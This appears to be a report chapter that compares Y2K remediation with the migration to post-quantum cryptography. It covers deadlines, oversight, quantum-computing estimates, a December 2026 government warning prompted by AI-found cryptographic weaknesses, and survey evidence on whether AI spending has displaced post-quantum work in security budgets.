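Both columns of the table need some caution. In 1999 only seven of the 24 agencies tracked their actual Y2K costs separately, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1999). The number of systems that agencies called critical also fell, from about 7,300 in September 1998 to 6,175 in December 1999. Some of the dropped systems had probably gone out of use, but an agency could also raise its percentage by reclassifying a late system as not critical.

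Estimates of the wider cost vary widely. The Commerce Department put the total for American government and business at about $100 billion, and the research company Gartner put it at $150 billion to $225 billion. Another research company, International Data Corporation, estimated the worldwide cost at $320 billion, and a *Newsweek* journalist estimated it at $500 billion. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, collected these figures and concluded that nobody may ever know the true cost.

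### What ended the neglect

John Koskinen, who led the American effort from February 1998, later called the date an "immutable deadline" in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020). The effect of that fixed date is clearest when compared with a deadline that agencies could miss. In the winter of 1997–98, OMB told agencies to have their repaired systems running by March 1999, eight months earlier than it had first planned. Only 13 of the 24 large agencies met that deadline. By mid-December, two weeks before the real one, 22 had finished every critical system and the other two had eight systems left between them.

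But the date had been just as fixed in 1971. People began to act differently only when it fell within the budgets and careers of those in charge, and when outsiders began to check on them.

The most visible check was a report card. From 1996, a House subcommittee under Representative Stephen Horn graded each agency. The government as a whole got a D in August 1998 and again in December, a B− in June 1999 and a B+ at the end. The Department of Energy told GAO that such public measures got senior managers' attention, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). OMB sorted agencies into three groups by progress and made the two slower groups report every month. It also said it might withhold money, according to Route Fifty's *OMB cracks 2000 whip, might suspend IT funds* (1997).

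Auditors applied another kind of pressure. The Defense Department's auditors issued more than 200 reports, and the department called auditing a major factor in its success. In Britain, Thomas recalls, most audit firms had told their clients by 1997 that they might not approve a company's accounts unless its essential systems were certified for 2000. A technical problem could therefore embarrass a chief executive within a year.

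The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, reminded companies that its anti-fraud rules covered their Y2K disclosures, and it took action against brokers who failed to report. Fear of lawsuits also made companies repair their systems, but it kept them quiet about what they had found until October 1998, when Congress limited the liability of firms that shared Y2K information in good faith. Many insurers added clauses that excluded Y2K losses, so companies had little reason to relax. Some firms later sued their insurers to recover the cost of repairs, according to The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise*.

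Congress also approved $3.35 billion in emergency money in October 1998, and the government let agencies rehire retired programmers without the usual cut in their pay or pensions. The Treasury said it could not have finished some of its critical systems without the extra funds.

The date was getting closer throughout, so nobody can separate the effect of the grades from that of the deadline. Most of the testimony that the grades helped comes from officials describing their own success. Still, the Federal Aviation Administration is a fairly good example of outside scrutiny working. In January 1998 GAO found that the agency had no central Y2K management, no complete list of its critical systems and no schedule. The agency set up a strong programme office in response, and GAO judged its progress excellent by September 1999.

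### What Y2K pushed aside

By 1999 Y2K had become the urgent problem that took people and money from other work. OMB's director called it the administration's foremost management objective. Many agencies banned all other changes to their computer systems until the new year to avoid breaking the repairs. The Senate Special Committee noted, as reassurance, that a large share of Y2K spending came out of existing technology budgets, but this left less money for other projects.

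Some of those projects happened sooner because of Y2K. A company that had planned to replace its accounting system in 2002 might do so in 1998 instead, to avoid repairing the old one. The Commerce Department thought such "shifting forward" offset part of the cost. It also led to a slump later, and news stories in 2003 still attributed the fall in equipment sales to the end of the Y2K boom.

GAO's high-risk report of February 1997 listed both computer security and Y2K. By January 2000 the Y2K work was finished, but the State Department's chief information officer testified that a lack of funds was stopping agencies from starting work to protect critical infrastructure. OMB explained the difference by saying that Y2K was finite, had a fixed deadline and needed no long-term research, while security threats kept changing. The comparison shows that two problems with the same official warning can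 get very different responses when only one has a deadline. It does not show that Y2K took money from security, because nobody has published a trend for security spending that would reveal a dip.

### Was the money wasted?

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, but a Pentagon system for processing satellite intelligence failed and did not fully recover until 3 January. Wind-shear alarms went down at eight sites for about two hours. By mid-February, 872 health care providers had sent Medicare more than 50,000 claims dated 1900 or 2099.

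The economist John Quiggin had doubted the danger in Australian newspapers before 2000. Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. His best evidence is that countries and firms that did little had no serious trouble. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country worked only on critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, as did many small firms everywhere. He also argues that people could have foreseen how few failures there would be. Gartner had predicted that 35 percent of failures would occur during 1999, as accounting years and forward-looking calculations reached 2000. When 1999 produced no critical failures, even at badly prepared organisations, he says people should have expected very few in 2000. In his view, organisations should have repaired a handful of essential systems and fixed the rest only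 if they failed.

Quiggin attributes the overspending to managers' incentive to avoid blame. A manager who recommended fixing systems only when they failed would get little credit if all went well and might be sued if it did not. Recommending that everything be checked carried no such risk, because a quiet New Year would look like success.

Defenders of the spending accept that the low level of disruption abroad was a surprise. The Senate Special Committee, which judged the American effort justified, offered several explanations. Countries that started late could use diagnostic software and published advice that others had paid for. Multinational companies repaired their own plants abroad and pressed their suppliers to do the same. Many organisations turned their clocks back, which postponed the problem, or ran operations by hand for a few days. Faults also went unreported. Thirty-two countries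 listed no incidents on an official international website, although reliable news services had reported some in many of them.

Quiggin has a good answer to the objection that Italy could wait and use other people's repairs. Australia could have done the same. The argument is harder to apply to the United States, because somebody had to produce the tools and repaired software that the latecomers used.

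Waiting for a failure can also be expensive when the computer controls machinery. On 31 December 1996 the control system at an aluminium plant subtracted the day of the year, 366, from 366. It got 0, which its programmers had not allowed for, and the plant shut down with damage to its equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania heard about the fault in time to override it there, which saved millions of dollars. This was a leap-year error, but storing years as two digits could have caused the same kind of damage.

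The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Italy did work on its critical systems, so its good fortune is evidence only against the rest of the effort, which in American agencies included fixing 97 percent of non-critical systems. Some private spending was plainly unnecessary. Thomas, who defends the effort, remembers suppliers refusing to certify equipment they knew contained no clock so that customers would buy replacements. Fears about chips inside machinery were also greatly exaggerated. Forecasts in late 1998 and early 1999 put the failure rate at 2 to 3 percent, but tests in late 1999 pointed to 0.001 percent.

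Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that IDC estimated hype had cost the world $70 billion, about a fifth of IDC's $320 billion total. The head of New Zealand's Y2K commission rejected the calculation because it relied on countries such as Russia and Vietnam, which depended much less on computers. A fifth is a guess, but a comparison of countries can't support Quiggin's claim of "most".

Even if Quiggin was right that the evidence was decisive by mid-1999, acting on it then would have saved the US government less than a quarter of its eventual Year 2000 spending, assuming that it spent evenly through the fiscal year. When the work is rushed at the end, there is little time to learn that the problem is smaller than people feared.

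### The preparedness paradox

The preparedness paradox is that when prevention works, nothing happens, and people conclude that they never needed it. The economist W. Brian Arthur told it as a joke about Y2K in *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?* (Arthur, 2000). In the joke, a German town hears a rumour that the year 1000 will bring rats, hires rat preventers at great expense, sees no rats and feels ashamed of having paid.

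The quiet outcome of the Year 2000 problem is equally consistent with successful repairs and an imaginary danger, so it cannot support either explanation. Evidence that could distinguish them includes what testers found before the date and what happened to similar organisations that did less to prepare, but governments collected little of it. Australia's official account of a national effort estimated at A$12 billion was a 17-page report that did not compare costs and benefits.

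In a 2000 survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers, 63 percent thought Y2K had been mostly hype. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, and programmes that governments had planned to run for years closed within months. In September, GAO warned that the government had not kept the same focused leadership on its other computer problems. Some of the benefits did last, much as Downs expected of a problem that has had a surge of attention. Koskinen said that no federal agency had a complete list of its computer systems before Y2K, and the repair work forced them all to make one.

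### Was the delay neglect?

The long delay before 1996 fails the first of the previous section's three tests, because there was hardly any Y2K work for a rival threat to push below trend. People neglected the problem without a surge of attention elsewhere. On the second test, nothing had made the repair less valuable, and the date was getting closer each year.

The third test, the cost of being late, has a less expected result. American agencies went from 21 percent of critical systems ready to 99.9 percent in 31 months, although they had started years after the New York Stock Exchange. Y2K is therefore evidence that late funding can sometimes make up for lost time. It helped that thousands of programmers could work on separate systems at once, that the repair needed no new science and that the deadline was known, unlike the deadline for moving to post-quantum cryptography. The extra cost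 of starting late was mostly overtime, emergency funds and hurried checks of systems that may not have needed them.

The argument that companies neglected the problem is stronger for systems they built in the 1980s and early 1990s. Managers could have required four-digit years in new systems at little cost, apart from some trouble exchanging data with older ones. Many did not, and whoever held their jobs ten years later had to pay for the fix.

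## Post-quantum migration: a slow risk without a date

The move to post-quantum cryptography (PQC) resembles the Y2K repairs, because the old methods are in millions of systems and finding them is often harder than replacing them. Unlike Y2K programmers, who knew to the second when the old code would fail, engineers replacing today's public-key encryption don't know even the decade in which quantum computers will break it. Without a natural deadline, governments have had to set their own. Then, in December 2026, a warning about AI put the migration in the headlines.

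### From Shor's algorithm to a standard

For about twenty years after Peter Shor published his algorithm in 1994, the response was mostly academic, because no quantum computer came close to running it on a real key. In 2015 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's secret communications, announced that it would move to quantum-resistant methods. In December 2016 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers around the world for candidate methods. It accepted 69, and researchers spent the next few years trying to break them.

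Researchers broke many of the candidates. In early 2022 a single researcher broke Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend on a laptop. That July NIST kept another candidate, SIKE, for further study, and within weeks two mathematicians broke it in about an hour on one ordinary processor.

In 2022, NIST chose four methods to standardise, and it published the first three standards on 13 August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Their security depends on the difficulty of finding the grid point nearest to a given position, which is easy on squared paper but, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard with so many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies on different mathematics, so it could serve as a fallback if the lattice methods were broken.

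Waiting for these standards was mostly sensible. A bank that had adopted SIKE in 2021 would have had to replace it a year later. But organisations could look for their old encryption before they knew what would replace it, and OMB's *Migrating to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2022) ordered federal agencies to start.

The government moved more slowly after the standards came out. According to the copy of the law on congress.wiki, Congress gave OMB, the White House's budget office, one year from the standards' publication to issue guidance on how agencies should set priorities and plan. That year ended in August 2025, but the guidance didn't come until June 2026.

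### Invented deadlines

The first firm dates applied to military and intelligence systems. In 2022 the NSA published a list of approved methods, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0). New purchases for national security systems must comply from 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026).

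Civilian agencies had been working towards a 2035 target for migrating. President Trump's executive order of 22 June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), brought part of that forward. It requires agencies to use post-quantum cryptography (PQC) for key exchange on their most important systems by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. Key exchange comes first because attackers can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it once they have a capable quantum computer ("harvest now, decrypt later").

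The order itself contains no 2035 date. That comes from the guidance OMB issued two days later, in which Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, gave agencies until 2035 to finish the remaining systems, depending on risk and on what suppliers offer. (Russell Vought is OMB's director.)

NIST completed its own timetable in October 2026 with *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026), which sets out how the old methods will lose approval. These are mainly RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a different problem and uses much shorter keys. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that NIST will deprecate both after 2030 at every approved key size. The 2024 draft would have deprecated only the weaker keys at that point. Agencies may still use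 a deprecated method if they accept the risk, but NIST will disallow both after 2035.

| Period | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–28 | New purchases for national security systems comply from January 2027 | Organisations find their old encryption and make a plan by 2028 | Every member state starts by the end of 2026 |
| 2030–31 | Key exchange on the most important federal systems by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 | Highest-priority systems by 2031 | High-risk uses by the end of 2030 |
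| 2035 | Remaining federal systems | All systems | Medium-risk uses, and as many others as feasible |

The British and European dates, both published in 2025, are guidance. The American dates bind federal agencies, but the order applies "subject to the availability of appropriations" and provides no money. In 2024 the White House estimated that the federal migration, excluding national security systems, would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, though the first federal estimate for Y2K was less than a third of the eventual cost.

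### Why it takes years

Few organisations know where all their encryption is. It may be in a web server, a door lock, an old payroll program from a supplier or a library inside that program. Vought told agencies that searching by hand is often not enough and that they should use software to scan code and network traffic. He also made inventories the main work of the first phase, in 2026 and 2027, although agencies had been required to compile them since late 2022.

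Agencies also depend on their suppliers, so an agency can't switch its email to PQC until the company that makes the email software adds support for it. Products for federal use have to pass a NIST programme that tests cryptographic components, and the June order directed NIST to speed up that programme.

Hardware is the slowest part, because some devices check software updates against a fixed key that the owner can change only by buying a new device. NSA (2026) advised buyers to deal with these keys early, since equipment bought today without quantum-resistant protection may stay vulnerable for its whole working life. Vought told agencies to time upgrades to match planned replacements, which saves money but makes the timing of the migration depend on the age of the equipment.

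Certificates depend on cooperation between independent organizations. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, which is a statement signed by a certificate authority that a certain public key belongs to that bank. The browser maker decides which authorities to trust. A post-quantum certificate is useful only after the authority, the browser and the server all support it.

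The new signatures are also large. In slides from March 2026, Regenscheid (2026), who works on the standards at NIST, listed a signature of 2,420 bytes and a public key of 1,312 bytes for the smallest version of ML-DSA. An elliptic-curve signature and public key take about 64 bytes each. Opening a typical secure web connection involves about five signatures and two public keys, so the total is

5 × 64 + 2 × 64 = 448 bytes with elliptic curves

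5 × 2,420 + 2 × 1,312 = 14,724 bytes with ML-DSA

That is 33 times as much data before the page starts to load. The difference would be barely noticeable on most home connections, but some older network equipment can't handle opening messages of that size, and a small sensor might have trouble with them.

### How large a quantum computer?

The basic unit of a quantum computer is the qubit. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so a useful machine has to combine many of them to make each reliable one. In 2012, a prominent estimate for breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key, a common size, was about a billion physical qubits. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå cut this to 20 million in 2019, for a computation taking eight hours. In May 2025, Gidney, a researcher at Google, cut it to less than one million, for a computation taking less than a week.

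Gidney's 2025 estimate assumes no better hardware than his 2019 one, including the same rate of one error per thousand operations. The savings came from better algorithms and error correction, and partly from letting the machine run longer. The 2019 estimate of 20 million qubits for eight hours comes to 160 million qubit-hours, and the 2025 estimate of a million qubits for a week comes to 168 million. The newer machine would be much easier to build but slower to use. At one key a week, an adversary could break about fifty RSA keys a year and would have to choose targets carefully.

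Elliptic-curve keys are easier for a quantum computer to break than RSA keys because they are shorter. In March 2026 Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes. Real machines remain far smaller. In late 2024 Google used a 105-qubit chip to show that error correction improves with scale.

Expert forecasts vary widely, with central dates from about 2038 to 2052. Hardware progress gives some warning, because a company has to build a thousand-qubit machine before a million-qubit one, but a better algorithm can appear suddenly.

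### Progress by layer

Key exchange on the web has migrated to post-quantum cryptography fastest. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, reported in October 2025 that more than half of its human traffic used post-quantum key exchange. By April 2026 the share had passed 65 percent.

Most of this traffic uses a hybrid key exchange. The browser sends the server two public values, one for an elliptic-curve exchange and one for ML-KEM. The server responds to both, and each side works out two secrets and combines them into a single key. An eavesdropper has to break both methods to read the conversation.

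Almost none of those users chose the hybrid. Google turned it on by default in Chrome in 2024, Apple followed in its 2025 operating systems, and Cloudflare did the same for the websites it serves. Adoption was much lower where buyers had to act for themselves. In June 2025 the security company F5 found that only 8.6 percent of the million most popular websites supported post-quantum key exchange. The two figures are compatible because a few very large sites and networks carry most traffic.

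In early 2026, no certificate authority trusted by the main browsers was issuing post-quantum certificates for public websites, and Google planned to begin accepting a more compact kind in Chrome in 2027. So a typical connection in 2026 was protected against someone who recorded it to decrypt later, but not against someone who later used a quantum computer to impersonate the website.

Progress inside governments is harder to judge. Agencies had to send OMB their migration plans by 22 October 2026, and Vought acknowledged that their inventories already included old systems that would be too difficult or costly to migrate. PQC migration has no public equivalent of the quarterly figures and grades used for Y2K, which makes it easier for agencies that fall behind to remain behind.

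### The warning of 2 December 2026

The December alarm began on 30 November, when Anthropic announced that unreleased versions of its Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an independent panel of cryptographers found the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic accepted that today's systems were unaffected but said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, whose extra regularity keeps keys small but might also give an attacker something to exploit. Many security specialists thought the announcement was overblown.

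Two days later the NSA issued a joint statement with the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. They said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some cryptography now in use, but that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". The officials named no companies or algorithms. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported the statement along with separate NSA advice that operators of national security systems should "immediately accelerate" their move to PQC.

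People therefore tried to work out the secret from the advice. The NSA had told operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that protect websites, signed software and cryptocurrencies, while temporarily allowing larger versions of old ones. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since a new quantum algorithm would be no great threat without a quantum computer to run it.

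Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The NSA's May 2025 guidance had already specified the same larger keys, so he would have expected them in the new advice with or without a new attack. Hurst has the better argument on this point, but other evidence did suggest something new. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that his company had received a briefing and that it was "a big deal".

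British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw no immediate threat. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' view that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. The same experts still advised businesses to move quickly, so they objected to the alarm more than to the advice. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it also urged organisations to move faster.

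Anthropic and OpenAI gave more details on 5 December. Each company, working on its own, had discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods used online while it was testing unreleased models. According to both, these findings were different from the lattice result, did not affect NIST's new standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, pointed out that nobody had said which methods were affected or whether the findings only weakened them. Both companies had an interest in sounding calm, because they used the statement to argue against restrictions on cryptographic research by American AI companies.

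### Did the fast issue help the slow one?

The warning clearly drew attention to the migration, which is usually handled by standards committees. Within about a day, American, British and Australian agencies were urging organisations to speed it up. Apple, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and four other technology companies issued a joint statement in support. AI had become the reason for security buyers to replace their old encryption, when it might have competed for their time.

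A shared remedy explains much of this. An organisation that fears an AI-assisted break of elliptic curves needs the same new software as one that fears a quantum computer. But most AI-assisted attacks exploit ordinary software bugs, and the defence against those is patching, which does nothing for old encryption. The events of December therefore don't show that alarm about AI generally helps slow-moving security work.

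It is also hard to say how much the warning changed beyond the headlines, because deadlines were already moving. In March, Google had brought its target forward to 2029, the executive order came in June, and NIST's final timetable came in October. Anthropic and OpenAI announced the only specific change of plan after the warning, moving their migrations from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. They had known about the weaknesses before the public did, so they were probably responding to the discovery rather than the publicity. They are also young companies with relatively little old equipment, unlike a hospital or a railway.

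The warning's effect on spending is unknown. Organisations had published no budgets since the warning, and the American fiscal year had begun two months earlier. Even good figures for early 2027 will be hard to interpret, because the CNSA 2.0 purchasing rule takes effect on 1 January, less than a month after the warning. A rise in orders from defence suppliers could be due to either the rule or the warning. Spending by companies that sell nothing to the government would show the warning's effect more clearly. Some of any increase may also be money moved from other security work, as much of the Y2K money was moved from other technology projects.

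The lattice result could lead some buyers to delay. A cautious manager might hesitate to spend millions on ML-KEM just after an AI model weakened the case for it, and might wait a year for something better. The hybrid method removes most of the reason to wait, because it fails only if both halves fail. OMB calls hybrids a resource-intensive stopgap, but they look more valuable after December, because either half could turn out to be weaker than people thought. Organisations can also build systems that let them change cryptographic methods without replacing the whole system, which engineers call cryptographic agility. This costs more at first, but AI models are finding new mathematical attacks, so the next change of method may come sooner than the last.

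### Y2K and PQC compared

| | Y2K | Post-quantum migration |
|---|---|---|
| Known date | 1 January 2000, fixed from the start | None; forecasts run from the early 2030s to the 2050s or later |
| Visible failure | Machines stopped and records showed wrong dates | Someone who decrypts recorded traffic leaves no trace, and a forged signature looks genuine |
| Ability to test | Engineers could set a clock forward and watch | Engineers can test whether new software works, but not when the old methods will fail or whether the new ones will hold |
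| Harm before the date | A few early faults | Adversaries can record data now and read it later |
| Enforcement | Auditors, regulators and public grades, mostly from 1996 | Binding dates for US agencies and purchasing rules for their suppliers; mostly guidance elsewhere |

Testing is less help with PQC migration than it was with Y2K, for two reasons. A Y2K manager could run a test and show the board a frozen security gate the next day, but nobody can give a board a similar demonstration with an RSA key. Also, a Y2K repair that passed its tests was finished, whereas the post-quantum algorithm SIKE survived five years of expert scrutiny before it was broken in an hour.

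Partial migration to post-quantum cryptography helps immediately. Once an organisation uses the new key exchange to send its most sensitive records, those it sends from then on are safe from a future quantum computer, even if the rest of the migration takes another ten years.

The 2030 and 2031 deadlines are more like the intermediate Y2K deadline of March 1999 than 1 January 2000, because nothing will visibly break if an agency misses them. In 1999, 11 of the 24 large agencies missed the March deadline. Purchasing rules are stronger because the penalty is immediate and falls on a particular company. The June order told officials to propose a rule by 19 December 2026 that would require federal contractors to meet NIST's standards, including those for PQC, by the end of 2030. A contractor that ignores the rule could lose its federal business, whether or not anyone has built a quantum computer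 by then.

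## What security buyers fund while AI dominates

American agencies and their contractors have deadlines for adopting post-quantum cryptography (PQC), but most companies decide for themselves when to pay for it, and AI is now the top priority in their security budgets.

### How a security budget is set

A chief information security officer (CISO) usually starts from last year's budget and negotiates changes with the finance chief. Salaries and contracts for existing tools take most of the money, and requirements from laws, auditors and insurers determine how some of the rest is spent. New projects compete for what is left.

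Suppose a company spends $20 million a year on security, of which $9 million goes to staff, $8 million to contract renewals and $1 million to audits and legal requirements. A new demand for a tenth of the budget would use up the $2 million left for anything new.

CISOs also have to show the board what the money achieved. In KPMG's *2026 Cybersecurity & Technology Risk Survey* of 310 security leaders at American organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 42 percent struggled to demonstrate the return on security spending. The respondents' main measures were the number of incidents, the rate at which staff fix known flaws and the average time to detect an attack. A patching drive can improve the rate of fixes within a month, but moving a payroll system to PQC improves none of these measures.

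An attack can increase an organisation's total security budget. *New world, new rules*, a 2025 survey by the consulting firm PwC, found that 78 percent of security and finance leaders expected their security budget to rise over the next year. Among organisations that had suffered a major attack, the figure was 88 percent, though they may also differ in other ways, such as size.

### The extra work from AI

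AI has greatly increased the number of known software flaws. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than 300 a day. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. Microsoft alone fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

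Each fix creates work for the organisations that use the software. They have to find out whether they run the affected version, test the patch, schedule a restart and then check that everything still works.

Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, a share that VulnCheck found has stayed steady. But 1.4 percent of 100,000 is about 1,400 flaws, against fewer than 700 in 2025, so the number that attackers exploit has at least doubled. That increase in a fast-moving threat justifies moving some staff, but not treating every patch as urgent, since about 98 or 99 in every 100 fix a flaw that attackers leave alone. However, nobody knows in advance which patches will matter.

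The engineers who patch a system would often also be the ones to change its encryption, and both jobs need the same test equipment and weekend shutdowns. A PQC migration could lose months to patching without any change in its budget, much as the FBI's fraud squads lost agents whose posts still existed on paper. No published survey measures how many hours migrations lose this way. Some patching work may also help the migration, because an organisation that replaces an old server to get security fixes may get software that supports the new encryption.

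### What the surveys found

Most of the evidence about security spending comes from firms that sell security products or advice. These firms have a reason to report that buyers are worried and unprepared, and their samples are not random. Their surveys are still the best available record of what buyers think they are doing.

PwC surveyed 3,887 business and technology executives in 72 countries between May and July 2025. It asked the 1,740 security leaders among them to choose their top three investments for the coming year's security budget from a list of sixteen. AI ranked first, chosen by 36 percent, and cloud security ranked second, chosen by 34 percent. Quantum computing ranked fourteenth, chosen by 8 percent.

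PwC's press release, *AI emerges as the top cybersecurity investment priority for companies* (2025), announced that 49 percent of organisations "haven’t considered or started implementing any quantum-resistant security measures". This figure has been repeated more widely than it should be, because it combines very different groups. In the full results, 33 percent were exploring the subject but had taken no steps, 7 percent could not say, and only 9 percent had not considered it and had no plans to. Another 29 percent were running pilots, and 22 percent were implementing something.

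KPMG found a similar level of activity at large American firms, with 27 percent actively implementing PQC. In the same survey, nearly 70 percent put more than 11 percent of their security budget into AI. If that 11 percent had been added in a single year, the total budget would have had to grow by about 12 percent to avoid cuts elsewhere. Only 17 percent of PwC's respondents expected growth of 11 percent or more, so on these figures AI would have reduced spending on other work at most organisations. But the calculation combines two samples and ignores that AI spending built up over several years and replaced some older tools.

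"AI spending" also combines protection for a company's own AI systems, defence against attackers who use AI, and AI tools for the security team. In PwC's 2025 survey, the most popular use of AI was threat hunting, which means searching a network for intruders who have already got in. Companies buy such tools partly in response to attackers and partly in the hope of cutting labour costs. If this spending displaces PQC, the cause is partly the new threat and partly the appeal of a new product.

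The consulting firm BCG and the expert network GLG surveyed 302 CISOs in March 2026 about spending by product. BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) ranks encryption and key management (tools that store an organisation's secret keys) 26th of 27 categories. Only 27 percent of the CISOs expected to spend more on it, compared with 69 percent for cloud security. But 63 percent expected no change, and 6 percent expected a cut. The category also includes much besides post-quantum cryptography (PQC), and a company may pay for PQC through its network or cloud contracts.

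Thales, which sells encryption and key management, commissioned S&P Global's 451 Research to survey more than 3,100 respondents. Cloud security came first among their spending priorities, AI security second and key management fourth, with about one respondent in five putting key management in their top three (Thales, 2026). The difference from BCG's result may come from the wording, since BCG asked where spending would change and Thales asked about priorities. A company can treat its keys as a high priority and still spend the same on them every year.

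Most of the CISOs BCG surveyed expected AI to enlarge the total security budget, at least for now. Asked how their organisation's use of AI would affect spending over three to five years, 49 percent expected an increase for a year or two before growth returned to normal, and 15 percent expected faster growth to last. Only 18 percent thought AI would mostly move money between categories.

### Did post-quantum work fall, stall or slow down?

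A single survey can show that AI ranks above quantum computing, but not that AI lowered quantum computing's rank. Quantum computing might have come fourteenth even in a year without AI. Testing for displacement requires asking the same question in successive years, which three sponsors have done.

PwC repeated its survey between May and July 2026 for *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), with 3,934 leaders in 71 countries. Entrust, a cryptography company that sells certificates and key-management products, paid the Ponemon Institute to survey 4,149 computing and security staff for *2026 Global State of Post-Quantum and Cryptographic Security Trends* (2026), which compares the results with the previous year's. The third source is Thales's annual survey.

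| Question | Sponsor | Earlier survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementing quantum-resistant measures | PwC | 22% | 21% |
| Not yet piloting or implementing them | PwC | 49% | 49% |
| Preparing for the post-quantum threat | Entrust | 41% | 38% |
| The same, United States only | Entrust | 48% | 40% |
| Testing in their own systems (of those preparing) | Entrust | 10% | 21% |
| Taking an inventory or making encryption easier to change (of those preparing) | Entrust | 38% | 32% |
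| Prototyping or evaluating PQC | Thales | 57% or 60% | 59% |
| Separate budget for AI security | Thales | 20% | 30% |
| Expecting a bigger security budget | PwC | 78% | 84% |

PwC's figures suggest that implementation stalled. In 2025, 29 percent of organisations were running pilots. If one pilot in four had become a full project within the year and nobody had dropped out, the share implementing would have risen to about 29 percent. Instead it fell by one point, a change that chance could easily produce with samples of this size. However, PwC surveyed different people each year, and some may have become stricter about what counts as implementing once they understood how much work it involves.

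Entrust's results are more mixed. Fewer organisations were preparing, and the eight-point fall in the United States is hard to dismiss as chance, although the summary doesn't include a good reason for it. Testing doubled among the organisations that were preparing. As a share of all respondents, it rose from about 4 to 8 percent, while inventories and similar groundwork fell from about 16 to 12 percent. Some organisations had moved on to testing, and fewer were starting the groundwork.

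Thales's figure changed little between 2025 and 2026, and it is unclear whether it rose or fell. A Thales blog post put the 2025 figure at 57 percent, but MSP Channel's *AI's fast-moving ecosystem is top GenAI-related security risk* reported 60 percent for the same measure. Fintech News Switzerland described the 2026 figure of 59 percent as a slight rise and said the question was about measures planned for the next 18 to 24 months, so some of the 59 percent may be plans.

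Together, the surveys show that the share of organisations working on PQC stopped growing over roughly the period in which more organisations budgeted for AI security. They don't show whether spending on PQC also slowed, because nobody asked how much organisations spent on it. With larger overall budgets, organisations already working on PQC could have spent more each year while that share stayed flat.

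Quantum work did no worse than other slow, unglamorous projects in PwC's survey. In 2025, 50 percent of organisations had fully implemented rules for classifying their data by sensitivity, and 48 percent had fully implemented tools that stop sensitive data from leaking out. A year later the figures were 49 and 48 percent. AI may have held all of these projects back, or shares like these may normally change slowly from year to year. Only surveys from before the AI boom could distinguish the two explanations, and only if they covered the same projects.

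Concern about quantum computing also appears to have fallen in PwC's results, from fourth in 2025 to seventh in 2026 among the threats that security leaders felt least prepared for. Attacks on AI systems account for one of those three places, because they were missing from the 2025 list and topped the 2026 list with 50 percent. The shares for cloud threats, third-party breaches and ransomware also rose, so PwC probably changed the list or the number of choices. It certainly changed the wording about budgets. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds*, reported that 58 percent now put AI in their top five priorities. The previous year's figure of 36 percent counted those who put AI in their top three, so comparing the two would exaggerate the rise.

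CISOs still ranked quantum computing fourth in 2026. They are closest to the problem and were more worried about it than the other executives, who have a say in the budget. British computer managers had likewise been more worried than other executives about the Year 2000 problem.

A better test would compare organisations within one survey. Displacement would look much more likely if those that gave AI the highest priority had made less progress on PQC than similar organisations that did not. PwC has the survey responses needed to make this comparison. It would have to account for size, because PwC found that organisations with revenue above $5 billion were further ahead on quantum measures, and large organisations can also afford more AI.

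All these surveys predate the heaviest patching. PwC finished the interviews for its 2026 survey in July, before Microsoft's record October for patches and the December warning about cryptography.

### What people in the trade report

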